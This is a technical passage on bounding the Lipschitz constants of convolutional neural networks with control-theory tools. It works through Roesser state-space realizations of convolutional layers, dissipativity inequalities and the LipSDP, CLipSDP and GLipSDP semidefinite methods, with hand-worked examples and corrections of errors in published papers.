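This has the standard form $x(i+1)=Ax(i)+Bu(i)$, $y(i)=Cx(i)+Du(i)$, with $A=0$, $B=1$, $C=-1$ and $D=1$. Setting $x(0)=0$ is equivalent to zero padding at the left end.

To bound the gain, give the state a storage function $V(x)=Px^2$ with $P\ge0$, and look for values of $P$ and $\gamma$ such that at every step

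$$P\,x(i+1)^2-P\,x(i)^2\;\le\;\gamma^2u(i)^2-y(i)^2 .$$

If squared values count as energy, the left side is the increase in stored energy and the right side is the energy supplied from outside. A system that always satisfies such an inequality is called dissipative with respect to that supply. Summing the inequality over $i=0,\dots,N-1$ reduces the left side to $P\,x(N)^2-P\,x(0)^2$, which is at least zero because $x(0)=0$. Therefore $\sum y(i)^2\le\gamma^2\sum u(i)^2$ for every length $N$.

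Substituting the state equations turns the condition into a quadratic form in $x$ and $u$, which is nonnegative for all values exactly when

$$\begin{pmatrix}P-1&1\\1&\gamma^2-P-1\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The diagonal entries and the determinant must be nonnegative. That requires $P>1$ and

$$\gamma^2\;\ge\;2+(P-1)+\frac1{P-1} .$$

A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, with equality when the number is 1. The smallest possible $\gamma^2$ is therefore 4, at $P=2$, which gives $\gamma=2$. This bound comes from a $2\times2$ matrix and equals the limit of the norms over all signal lengths. Other choices of $P$ give valid but looser bounds, such as $\gamma\approx2.12$ for both $P=1.5$ and $P=3$.

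At the optimum the quadratic form is $(x+u)^2$, so the energy balance is exact:

$$4u(i)^2-y(i)^2=2u(i)^2-2x(i)^2+\big(u(i)+u(i-1)\big)^2 .$$

Summed over a whole signal surrounded by zeros, it gives

$$\sum_i y(i)^2=4\sum_i u(i)^2-\sum_i\big(u(i)+u(i-1)\big)^2 .$$

The further neighbouring pixels are from summing to zero, the further the filter's gain falls below 2. The pixels $1,-1,1$ produce the outputs $1,-2,2,-1$, whose energy is 10, whereas a gain of 2 would give 12. The difference comes from the two ends, where a pixel has a zero for a neighbour, and since every finite signal has ends, the gain is always below 2.

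The storage function measures the most by which the stored pixel can make the remaining output energy exceed four times the energy of the later pixels. For a stored pixel of 1, this limit is $P=2$. If all later pixels are zero, the next output is $-1$ and the excess is 1. If the later pixels alternate in sign and fade out very slowly, the excess is almost 2.

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, use the same idea for one-dimensional filters with any number of channels. For $y(i)=\sum_{j=0}^{r}K(j)\,u(i-j)$, the state lists the last $r$ inputs, oldest first, and

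$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&I\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\I\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}K(r)&\cdots&K(1)\end{pmatrix},\quad D=K(0).$$

Multiplying by $A$ moves every stored input up one place and drops the oldest, and $B$ inserts the newest at the bottom. The weights appear only in $C$ and $D$. With $c_{\text{in}}$ input channels the state has $r\,c_{\text{in}}$ entries, $P$ becomes a symmetric matrix with $V(x)=x^\top Px$, and the inequality becomes

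$$\begin{pmatrix}P&0\\0&\gamma^2I\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\C&D\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}P&0\\0&I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\C&D\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

For the filter $[1,0,-1]$, $P=2I$ satisfies this with $\gamma=2$, because the quadratic form reduces to $(u(i)+u(i-2))^2$. This value is the exact limit, whereas the reshaping bound gave about 2.45. The inequality is always exact in one dimension, where the smallest feasible $\gamma$ equals the maximum of the frequency response.

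Deep-learning software usually centres the kernel, so an output depends on pixels to its right and left. As Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *LipKernel*, shifting the indices turns such a kernel into the one-sided form above. This shift moves the output by a few pixels without changing its norm.

Different states can reproduce the same filter. For a filter with three input channels and one output channel, storing the last $r$ pixels, as above, takes $3r$ numbers. The system can instead store the amounts that those pixels will add to the next $r$ outputs, which takes only $r$ numbers. Each choice of matrices that reproduces the filter is called a realization of it. To keep the state small, a realization can store inputs when there are few input channels and partial sums when there are few output channels.

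### Rows and columns

In an image, information has to travel in two directions. Robert Roesser proposed a state-space model for this in a 1975 paper on linear image processing. Let $i_1$ number the rows from the top and $i_2$ the columns from the left. The Roesser model has two states,

$$\begin{aligned}
x_1(i_1+1,i_2)&=A_{11}x_1(i_1,i_2)+A_{12}x_2(i_1,i_2)+B_1u(i_1,i_2),\\
x_2(i_1,i_2+1)&=A_{21}x_1(i_1,i_2)+A_{22}x_2(i_1,i_2)+B_2u(i_1,i_2),\\
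y(i_1,i_2)&=C_1x_1(i_1,i_2)+C_2x_2(i_1,i_2)+Du(i_1,i_2).
\end{aligned}$$

The state $x_1$ passes from each pixel to the one below it, and $x_2$ passes to the one on its right. Both start at zero, with $x_1(0,i_2)=0$ along the top edge and $x_2(i_1,0)=0$ along the left edge. An output can then depend only on pixels in its own row or above and in its own column or to the left. The recursion could start from any other corner instead of the upper left.

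Gramlich and colleagues proved that every convolutional layer has a realization of this kind. Their direct construction stores each input pixel that the kernel still needs once in $x_1$ and once in $x_2$, for a total of $2r(r+1)$ pixels, or 12 for a $3\times3$ kernel. To find smaller realizations, they used a control-engineering toolbox that works with symbolic variables, but it becomes too slow for layers with many channels.

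Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers*, replaced the toolbox with an explicit formula, which extends a 1987 construction for single-channel filters. For a kernel with $(r_1+1)\times(r_2+1)$ positions, they arrange its matrices in reverse order in one large array $\mathcal K$, with $K(r_1,r_2)$ at the top left and $K(0,0)$ at the bottom right. Cutting off the last block row and the last block column then gives four of the blocks in the model:

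$$\mathcal K=\left(\begin{array}{c|c}A_{12}&B_1\\\hline C_2&D\end{array}\right),\qquad \mathcal K_{ab}=K(r_1-a,\;r_2-b)\quad\text{for }0\le a\le r_1,\;0\le b\le r_2 .$$

The other blocks contain only zeros and ones:

$$A_{11}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\I&0\end{pmatrix},\quad C_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&I\end{pmatrix},\quad A_{21}=0,\quad A_{22}=\begin{pmatrix}0&I\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\I\end{pmatrix}.$$

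For a $3\times3$ kernel, with $K_{21}$ short for $K(2,1)$, the full set of matrices is

$$A=\left(\begin{array}{cc|cc}0&0&K_{22}&K_{21}\\I&0&K_{12}&K_{11}\\\hline0&0&0&I\\0&0&0&0\end{array}\right),\quad B=\left(\begin{array}{c}K_{20}\\K_{10}\\\hline0\\I\end{array}\right),\quad C=\left(\begin{array}{cc|cc}0&I&K_{02}&K_{01}\end{array}\right),\quad D=K_{00}.$$

Like the one-dimensional state, $x_2$ stores the last $r_2$ pixels of the current image row. The state $x_1$ stores partial sums. At each pixel, the system applies every row of the kernel to the same stretch of $r_2+1$ pixels. Row 0 of the kernel contributes to the current output, row 1 to the output one pixel below, and so on down to row $r_1$. The system adds these contributions to the partial sums in $x_1$ and passes the sums to the next image row. When the system reaches a given pixel, the last block of $x_1$ contains the total contribution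 of the image rows above to that output.

Pauli and colleagues prove the formula by comparing transfer functions, in which each one-pixel delay becomes a factor $z_1^{-1}$ or $z_2^{-1}$. Both the kernel and the state equations have the transfer function

$$G(z_1,z_2)=\begin{pmatrix}z_1^{-r_1}I&\cdots&z_1^{-1}I&I\end{pmatrix}\;\mathcal K\;\begin{pmatrix}z_2^{-r_2}I\\\vdots\\z_2^{-1}I\\I\end{pmatrix}.$$

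The matrices $A_{11}$ and $C_1$ produce the powers of $z_1$, and $A_{22}$ and $B_2$ produce the powers of $z_2$. Setting $z_1=e^{\mathrm i\omega_1}$ and $z_2=e^{\mathrm i\omega_2}$ gives the layer's frequency response. This response factors into a row of phases, a flattened kernel and a column of phases, the same factorization used in the reshaping bound.

The state has $c_{\text{out}}r_1$ entries in $x_1$ and $c_{\text{in}}r_2$ in $x_2$. Pauli and colleagues show that no Roesser realization has fewer state entries in total when the layer has the same number $c$ of input and output channels and the corner matrix $K(r_1,r_2)$ is invertible. In their proof, setting $z_1=z_2$ turns any realization into a one-dimensional system with the same number of state entries. This system's longest delay is $r_1+r_2$ steps, and its weight at that delay is $K(r_1,r_2)$ alone. Because this matrix is invertible,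 all $c$ channels of a pixel still affect the output $r_1+r_2$ steps later, so the state needs at least $c(r_1+r_2)$ entries.

The formula may produce more states than necessary when the numbers of input and output channels differ. For example, a kernel that is one row high has $r_1=0$, so the realization stores only inputs. With three input channels and one output channel, it uses $3r_2$ states, as in the earlier example, although $r_2$ would be enough.

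### Stride, dilation and volumes

With a stride of 2, shifting the image by one pixel doesn't simply shift the output, so the state equations above don't apply directly. Pauli and colleagues cut the image into patches of $s\times s$ pixels, where $s$ is the stride, and treat each patch as a pixel with $s^2c_{\text{in}}$ channels. This leaves the length of the image vector unchanged and turns the layer into a convolution with stride 1 on a coarser grid.

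For $[1,-1]$ with stride 2, each patch is a pair of neighbouring pixels. The system needs no state, and $D=(-1\;\;1)$ gives the layer's true norm of $\sqrt2$, compared with 2 without striding. Whenever the patches under the kernel do not overlap, the system needs no state and the bound is the spectral norm of a single matrix.

A dilated convolution leaves gaps between the pixels that the kernel reads. Filling the gaps with zeros gives an ordinary, larger kernel, so a $3\times3$ kernel with one-pixel gaps becomes a $5\times5$ kernel. The zeros add no weights, but the state doubles in size because it has to carry pixels across the gaps.

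Kernels for videos or medical scans move in three directions. The realization then has three states: $x_1$ stores partial sums, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ store input values. For a kernel with $(r_1+1)(r_2+1)(r_3+1)$ positions, they have $c_{\text{out}}r_1$, $c_{\text{in}}r_2(r_3+1)$ and $c_{\text{in}}r_3$ entries. (The general formula in the paper gives $c_{\text{in}}r_2r_3$ for the middle state, which is too small for its own $2\times2\times2$ example.)

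### The inequality for one layer

The two-dimensional inequality has one storage matrix for each direction, $P_1$ for $x_1$ and $P_2$ for $x_2$. Write $A$, $B$ and $C$ for the matrices assembled from the blocks, as in the $3\times3$ example. If there are positive semidefinite $P_1$ and $P_2$ with

$$\begin{pmatrix}P_1&0&0\\0&P_2&0\\0&0&\gamma^2I\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\C&D\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}P_1&0&0\\0&P_2&0\\0&0&I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\C&D\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,$$

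then the Lipschitz constant of the layer is at most $\gamma$ on images of every height and width. The unknowns $P_1$, $P_2$ and $\gamma^2$ all enter linearly, so a semidefinite program can find the smallest feasible $\gamma^2$. Gramlich and colleagues prove the result for images, building on a theorem from two-dimensional control theory, and Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, extend it to any number of dimensions. The proof has four steps.

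1. *Apply the inequality at one pixel.* Take two input images and let $u$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ stand for the differences between their inputs, states and outputs. The bias cancels, so these differences obey the linear state equations. Multiply the matrix inequality from both sides by the vector with entries $x_1(i_1,i_2)$, $x_2(i_1,i_2)$ and $u(i_1,i_2)$. With $V_1(x_1)=x_1^\top P_1x_1$ and $V_2(x_2)=x_2^\top P_2x_2$, this gives
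$$V_1(x_1(i_1+1,i_2))+V_2(x_2(i_1,i_2+1))\le V_1(x_1(i_1,i_2))+V_2(x_2(i_1,i_2))+\gamma^2\|u(i_1,i_2)\|^2-\|y(i_1,i_2)\|^2 .$$
The energy that a pixel hands down and to the right is at most the energy that arrives from above and from the left, plus the supply at that pixel.

2. *Sum over a rectangle* of $N_1$ rows and $N_2$ columns.

3. *Cancel the telescoping terms.* Within each column, the energy $V_1$ that leaves one pixel is the energy that arrives at the pixel below, so only the values at the top and bottom edges survive. The same happens to $V_2$ within each row. The sum becomes
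$$\sum_{i_2}\big[V_1(x_1(N_1,i_2))-V_1(x_1(0,i_2))\big]+\sum_{i_1}\big[V_2(x_2(i_1,N_2))-V_2(x_2(i_1,0))\big]\le\sum_{i_1,i_2}\big(\gamma^2\|u\|^2-\|y\|^2\big).$$

4. *Use the boundary.* The states are zero along the top and left edges, and the storage along the other two edges is nonnegative. The left side is therefore at least zero, and $\sum\|y\|^2\le\gamma^2\sum\|u\|^2$.

The rectangle can be as large as we like, so the bound covers full padding. It also covers the other padding conventions, because they only discard outputs, which can't raise the left-hand sum. In the inequality from the paper by Gramlich and colleagues, $Q$ weights the output and $R$ the input. An implementation needs $Q=-I$ and $R=\gamma^2I$ to give a gain bound, but the text after their theorem prints both with the opposite sign. With the printed signs, $P_1=P_2=0$ and $\gamma=0$ would satisfy the inequality for every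 kernel.

Step 3 is also why $P_1$ and $P_2$ have to be separate blocks. A term that multiplied $x_1$ by $x_2$ would involve $x_1(i_1+1,i_2)$ and $x_2(i_1,i_2+1)$, which belong to different pixels, so it would not cancel in the sum. In one dimension $P$ can be any positive semidefinite matrix and the inequality is exact, but in two dimensions the restriction to separate blocks can make the bound too large. Pauli and colleagues note that the size of this excess depends on the realization.

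Every feasible $\gamma$ is at least the maximum of the frequency response. If the input is a wave, the states are waves of the same frequency, and moving to the next pixel only multiplies them by a number of magnitude one. The storage terms in step 1 then cancel at every pixel, which leaves $\|F(\omega_1,\omega_2)v\|\le\gamma\|v\|$ for every frequency and every vector $v$.

### A two-dimensional kernel by hand

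The kernel with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which takes differences in both directions, has $r_1=r_2=1$. Reading the blocks off the array gives

$$x_1(i_1+1,i_2)=x_2-u,\qquad x_2(i_1,i_2+1)=u,\qquad y=x_1-x_2+u,$$

with everything on the right taken at pixel $(i_1,i_2)$. The state $x_2$ is the pixel to the left, and $x_1$ is what the row above contributes to the current output. The linear matrix inequality is

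$$\begin{pmatrix}P_1-1&1&-1\\1&P_2-P_1-1&P_1+1\\-1&P_1+1&\gamma^2-P_1-P_2-1\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The frequency response peaks at 4, on the checkerboard pattern of alternating $+1$ and $-1$, so $\gamma^2$ can be no smaller than 16. We can also use the checkerboard to find values of $P_1$ and $P_2$ to try with $\gamma^2=16$. At a pixel where $u=1$, the left neighbour gives $x_2=-1$ and the row above gives $x_1=2$. The output is $y=2+1+1=4$, so $y^2=\gamma^2u^2$ and the quadratic form must be zero at the vector $(2,-1,1)$. A positive semidefinite matrix whose quadratic form is zero at a vector also maps that vector to zero. The first row then requires $2(P_1-1)-2=0$, so $P_1=2$, and the second requires $P_2=2P_1+4=8$.

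With these values the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1\\1&5&3\\-1&3&5\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 0, 3 and 8. It is positive semidefinite, so $\gamma=4$ is feasible, and it equals the exact limit. Written as a sum of squares, the quadratic form is $(x_1+x_2-u)^2+4(x_2+u)^2$.

The values 2 and 8 also follow from the one-dimensional example. Let $v=u-x_2$ be the difference along the row. The one-dimensional balance bounds the energy of $y$ by four times that of $v$, with storage $2x_1^2$, and the energy of $v$ by four times that of $u$, with storage $2x_2^2$. Multiplying the second balance by 4 and adding it to the first turns the second storage into $8x_2^2$ and bounds the energy of $y$ by 16 times that of $u$.

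On a finite image, the squares account for the difference between the output energy at a gain of 4 and the actual output energy. For example, a $2\times2$ checkerboard surrounded by zeros has energy 4, so a gain of 4 would give an output energy of 64. The actual output is a $3\times3$ pattern with rows $(1,-2,1)$, $(-2,4,-2)$ and $(1,-2,1)$, and energy 36. Summed over all pixels, the two squares contribute $12+16=28$, which equals $64-36$, and all of it arises at the borders of the checkerboard.

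### The size of the problem

The inequality has one row for each state entry and one for each input channel. For a $3\times3$ kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have 128 entries each, so the dimension is $128+128+64=320$ for any image size. The unrolled matrix for a $224\times224$ image has a dimension of about 3.2 million. The table gives the dimension of the inequality for other layers with the same channel counts.

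| Layer | State entries | Inputs per step | Dimension of the LMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times1$ | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| $2\times2$, stride 2 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| $3\times3$ | 256 | 64 | 320 |
| $3\times3$, stride 2 | 192 | 256 | 448 |
| $5\times5$ | 512 | 64 | 576 |
| $3\times3$ with one-pixel gaps | 512 | 64 | 576 |
| $3\times3\times3$ | 640 | 64 | 704 |
| $3\times3$, storing all inputs in both states | 768 | 64 | 832 |

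Gramlich and colleagues timed the methods on 100 random $3\times3$ kernels with one input and one output channel. The time for the two-dimensional methods did not depend on the image width. The time for LipSDP, applied to the unrolled matrix, grew with roughly the eleventh power of the width, so doubling the width multiplied the time by about 2,000. The time to compute the norm of the unrolled matrix grew with about the eighth power, though power iteration avoids most of that computation.

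For a single layer, the frequency-based methods need less computation than the semidefinite program and cover all image sizes. The semidefinite program is worth using only when activation functions come between the layers.

The number of channels still limits what a solver can handle. In the $3\times3$ example with 64 channels, $P_1$ and $P_2$ together contain 16,512 unknowns. A standard interior-point solver builds a dense matrix with one row and one column per unknown, which takes about 2.2 gigabytes of memory in this example. With 128 channels, the matrix takes about 35 gigabytes.

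## Bounding a whole network with activation functions

Semidefinite methods describe an activation function by a quadratic inequality between the change in its input and the change in its output. The inequality holds for every pair of inputs, so these methods don't need to list which neurons are active in each region of the input space. LipSDP applied this idea to fully connected networks in 2019. CLipSDP (2023) and GLipSDP (2024) combine the inequality with the state equations of convolutions to bound the Lipschitz constants of convolutional networks at every image size.

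### Slope restriction

A function $\sigma$ of one variable is slope-restricted on $[\alpha,\beta]$ if

$$\alpha\le\frac{\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)}{a-b}\le\beta\quad\text{for all } a\neq b,$$

so that every chord of its graph has a slope in that interval. ReLU and tanh have slopes in $[0,1]$, and the sigmoid has slopes in $[0,\tfrac14]$.

Run a network on two different inputs and look at one of its neurons. Let $\Delta z$ be the difference between the neuron's two inputs and $\Delta w$ the difference between its two outputs. For slopes in $[0,1]$, $\Delta w=q\,\Delta z$ with some $q$ between 0 and 1, and therefore

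$$\Delta w\,(\Delta z-\Delta w)=q(1-q)\,\Delta z^2\ge0 .$$

Conversely, if two numbers satisfy this inequality, either their ratio is in $[0,1]$ or both are zero, so for a single neuron the inequality is equivalent to the slope condition. The absolute value, unlike ReLU, violates it. Moving from 0 to $-1$ gives $\Delta z=-1$ and $\Delta w=1$, and the product is $-2$.

For a layer of neurons, multiply each neuron's inequality by its own weight $\lambda_i\ge0$ and add them up. With $\Lambda$ the diagonal matrix of these weights,

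$$2\,\Delta w^\top\Lambda\,(\Delta z-\Delta w)\ge0 .$$

Control engineers call $\Lambda$ a multiplier. The solver chooses it, and a good choice puts more weight on the neurons that matter most for the bound.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, built LipSDP on this inequality. Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, and suppose that some $\rho$ and $\Lambda$ satisfy

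$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta y\|^2\;\ge\;2\,\Delta w^\top\Lambda\,(\Delta z-\Delta w)$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$, including pairs that the network could never produce. For pairs that it does produce, the right side is nonnegative, so $\|\Delta y\|\le\sqrt\rho\,\|\Delta x\|$. Substituting $\Delta z=W_1\Delta x$ and $\Delta y=W_2\Delta w$ turns the condition into a linear matrix inequality:

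$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho I&-W_1^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W_1&2\Lambda-W_2^\top W_2\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

LipSDP minimizes $\rho$ subject to this inequality. The resulting bound never exceeds the norm product, because $\Lambda=\|W_2\|^2I$ and $\rho=\|W_1\|^2\|W_2\|^2$ always satisfy the inequality. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) argues that with half this multiplier, $\Lambda=\tfrac12\|W_2\|^2I$, some $\rho$ always satisfies it. This is false for the single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where the matrix has a zero on the diagonal and a nonzero entry in the same row, so no $\rho$ satisfies the inequality.

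### The absolute value as a ReLU network

For the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$, the norm product is 2 and the true constant is 1. Its weight matrices are $W_1=(1,-1)^\top$ and $W_2=(1,1)$. The two neurons play symmetric roles, so try the same multiplier $\lambda$ for both:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho&-\lambda&\lambda\\-\lambda&2\lambda-1&-1\\\lambda&-1&2\lambda-1\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

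The lower right block has eigenvalue $2\lambda-2$ in the direction $(1,1)$, which requires $\lambda\ge1$, and eigenvalue $2\lambda$ in the direction $(1,-1)$. The first row involves only the direction $(1,-1)$, so the remaining condition is $\rho\ge\lambda$. The smallest feasible $\rho$ is 1, at $\lambda=1$, so the semidefinite bound equals the true constant. At this point the quadratic form is the single square $(\Delta x-\Delta w_1+\Delta w_2)^2$.

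If the two neurons have slopes $q_1$ and $q_2$ between two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, the output changes by $(q_1-q_2)\Delta x$. Since both slopes are in $[0,1]$, $q_1-q_2$ is between $-1$ and $1$.

Applying this network to every pixel of an image gives a convolutional network with two $1\times1$ kernels. These kernels need no state, so the matrix inequality is the same as the one above. The norm product is 2 and the semidefinite bound is 1 for every image height and width.

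The bound isn't always exact. Changing the last layer to $W_2=(1,-1)$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$, which has constant 1, but LipSDP returns 2. The output changes by $(q_1+q_2)\Delta x$, and although $q_1+q_2$ is always 1 for this network, the matrix inequality allows any two slopes in $[0,1]$. Because the biases cancelled when we took differences, LipSDP's bound holds for every choice of biases and every activation with slopes in $[0,1]$. A lower value would be wrong for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+1)$, which has the same weights and has slope 2 around zero.

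In the LipSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues compare their bounds with $\|W_L\cdots W_1\|$, the norm of the network with its activations removed, which they call a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This norm can exceed the Lipschitz constant, as it does for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, where it is 2 and the true constant is 1. But it is a lower bound on what LipSDP can return, because LipSDP's bound must hold for every activation with slopes in $[0,1]$, including the identity. A LipSDP value close to the norm therefore leaves the solver little room for improvement, but the constant of the trained ReLU network could still be smaller.

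### Several layers, and an error in the published method

With more hidden layers, LipSDP adds one slope inequality per layer. For two hidden layers the condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho I&-W_1^\top\Lambda_1&0\\-\Lambda_1W_1&2\Lambda_1&-W_2^\top\Lambda_2\\0&-\Lambda_2W_2&2\Lambda_2-W_3^\top W_3\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 ,$$

and deeper networks continue the same pattern along the diagonal. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* describes LipSDP's bounds as the least conservative with a polynomial-time guarantee.

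The original paper offered three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds an unknown for every pair of neurons. LipSDP-Network is wrong, although it was supposed to be the most accurate of the three.

The reasoning behind it was that all neurons share the same activation function, so a chord between any two points on its graph has a slope in $[0,1]$, even if the points belong to different neurons. The paper therefore allowed terms of the form

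$$(\Delta w_i-\Delta w_j)\big((\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)-(\Delta w_i-\Delta w_j)\big)$$

with any nonnegative weight, as if they could never be negative. But $\Delta z_i$ and $\Delta z_j$ are changes that start from different points of the graph, and the two changes need not have similar slopes.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the error and gave a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's input rises from $-1.5$ to 0 and its output stays at 0. The second neuron's input rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. The input changes differ by $0.5$ and the output changes by $-1$, so the term above is $-1.5$. (With the factor of 2 from the slope inequality it is $-3$. The paper prints $-2$, but only the sign matters.)

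Their second counterexample shows how badly the resulting bound can fail. The network

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5$$

approximates the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and its slope exceeds 0.9 near $x=-1$. Both neurons have the same input weight, so a multiplier that contains only the pair term removes the off-diagonal blocks of the matrix inequality altogether. The inequality then holds for every positive $\rho$, however small, and LipSDP-Network would certify a Lipschitz constant of almost zero.

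Pauli and colleagues restored the theorem by requiring $\Lambda$ to be diagonal, which leaves LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer intact. Three of the five LipSDP authors accepted the correction in a later paper, *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022), which notes that in general only the diagonal case certifies the constant. The near-perfect accuracy that the original paper reported for LipSDP-Network is therefore not evidence of a good bound. From here on, LipSDP means the version with one multiplier per neuron unless stated otherwise.

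The correct versions can handle a convolutional network only after each convolution is unrolled for a fixed image size. The number of neurons then grows with the number of pixels. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, LipSDP took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. A convolutional layer with five output channels of $24\times24$ pixels has 2,880 neurons.

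### Sharing multipliers along a signal

Pauli and colleagues first combined slope restriction with state equations in their 2022 paper on one-dimensional convolutional networks, which process signals such as audio or medical recordings. The method adds the slope inequality to each layer's energy balance and uses the same multipliers at every position, so a layer with $c$ output channels has $c$ multipliers regardless of the signal length $N$. Unrolled LipSDP has $cN$ multipliers for the same layer.

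Using fewer multipliers makes the bound somewhat less accurate. The paper's first test used a network with random weights, three convolutional layers, kernels three positions wide and channel counts of 1, 3, 5 and 10. On short signals, LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer both gave tighter bounds than the new method. For signals longer than 15, the new method gave a tighter bound than LipSDP-Layer, while LipSDP's computing time rose drastically. LipSDP-Layer has only one multiplier for all the channels of a layer, which would explain why its bound was looser on longer signals.

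In a second test, on six networks with different channel counts, the new method's bounds were comparable to LipSDP's and clearly below the norm product. These networks were small, and the first comparison used only one random network, so the length of 15 has no significance beyond that example.

### CLipSDP: the network as one feedback system

Gramlich and colleagues extended the approach to images by writing the whole convolutional part as one two-dimensional system. They stack the downward states of all layers into a single vector $x_1$ and the rightward states into $x_2$. At each pixel, $z$ collects the inputs of all the activation functions in the network and $w$ collects their outputs. The state equations of the separate layers then combine into

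$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1(i_1+1,i_2)\\x_2(i_1,i_2+1)\\z(i_1,i_2)\\y(i_1,i_2)\end{pmatrix}=M\begin{pmatrix}x_1(i_1,i_2)\\x_2(i_1,i_2)\\w(i_1,i_2)\\u(i_1,i_2)\end{pmatrix}+m,\qquad w(i_1,i_2)=\sigma\big(z(i_1,i_2)\big),$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the weights and the vector $m$ the biases. A linear system whose output passes through a fixed nonlinear function and returns as an input is a Lur'e system, after A. I. Lur'e, who studied the stability of such systems in the 1940s. As the paper notes, a 1995 book by Suykens and colleagues had already described fully connected networks in this way.

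The network is not recurrent, despite the word "feedback", because $M$ makes the entries of $z$ in each layer depend only on the entries of $w$ from the layer before. One can therefore compute the layers in order, applying the activation between them.

For the Lipschitz constant, take the difference between two runs. The biases in $m$ cancel and the linear part stays the same. The activation becomes

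$$\Delta w=\sigma(z+\Delta z)-\sigma(z),$$

which depends on the value of $z$ in the first run and so varies from pixel to pixel. This would be awkward if the method needed the exact function. It needs only the slope inequality, which holds for every $z$ with the same multiplier $\Lambda$.

The energy balance at one pixel then gains one term compared with that of a single layer. With $x_1$, $x_2$, $z$, $w$, $u$ and $y$ now standing for differences, the requirement is

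$$V_1(x_1(i_1+1,i_2))+V_2(x_2(i_1,i_2+1))\le V_1(x_1)+V_2(x_2)+\gamma^2\|u\|^2-\|y\|^2-2w^\top\Lambda(z-w),$$

where everything on the right belongs to pixel $(i_1,i_2)$. For real activations the last term is never positive, so we can drop it and the inequality still holds. What remains is the energy balance for one layer, and summing it over the image gives $\|y\|\le\gamma\|u\|$ as before.

Requiring the balance to hold for all values of $x_1$, $x_2$, $w$ and $u$ gives one large linear matrix inequality. It has a row for each state entry, each activation channel and each input channel. For 16 layers with $3\times3$ kernels and 32 channels throughout, this gives $2{,}048+480+32=2{,}560$ rows at any image size. A second matrix inequality covers the dense head, and the two share a matrix that weights the channels of the last convolutional layer.

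### GLipSDP: one small inequality per layer

GLipSDP, which Pauli and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper on general architectures, replaces the large inequality with a chain of small ones. The derivation works backwards from the output. Let $V_l$ be the squared distance between two outputs of the last layer, $l$. Define $V_{l-1}$ as the value of $V_l$ after two inputs to layer $l$ have passed through it, and continue in this way back to the network's input. $V_0$ then gives the squared output distance for any two images. The smallest $\gamma$ for which $V_0\le\gamma^2\|\Delta u\|^2$ holds for every pair of images is the exact Lipschitz constant.

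These exact functions are far too complicated to compute. GLipSDP replaces each of them with a quadratic function of the difference between the two signals,

$$V_k=\sum_{i}\Delta_k(i)^\top X_k\,\Delta_k(i),$$

where $\Delta_k(i)$ is the difference at pixel $i$ after layer $k$. The matrix $X_k$ has one row and one column per channel and is the same at every pixel. At the two ends, $X_l=I$ and $X_0=\rho I$. The semidefinite program looks for matrices $X_1,\dots,X_{l-1}$ such that no layer can raise the value, that is, $V_{k-1}\ge V_k$ for every pair of signals that enters layer $k$. Chaining these inequalities gives

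$$\rho\,\|\Delta u\|^2=V_0\ge V_1\ge\cdots\ge V_l=\|\Delta y\|^2 ,$$

so $\sqrt\rho$ bounds the Lipschitz constant.

To see what the matrices $X_k$ do, take the earlier example in which $W_1$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, $W_2$ does the opposite, and a ReLU sits between them. The last layer requires $X_1\succeq W_2^\top W_2$, and the smallest choice is

$$X_1=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

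This matrix gives little weight to changes in the first coordinate because the last layer shrinks them. ReLU can't increase a weighted sum of squared changes, even when each coordinate has its own weight, so the first layer only has to satisfy $\rho I\succeq W_1^\top X_1W_1$. The right side is the identity, so $\rho=1$ and the bound is exact. The norm product corresponds to restricting $X_1$ to multiples of the identity. The smallest multiple that works here is $X_1=4I$, which gives $\rho=16$ and a bound of 4.

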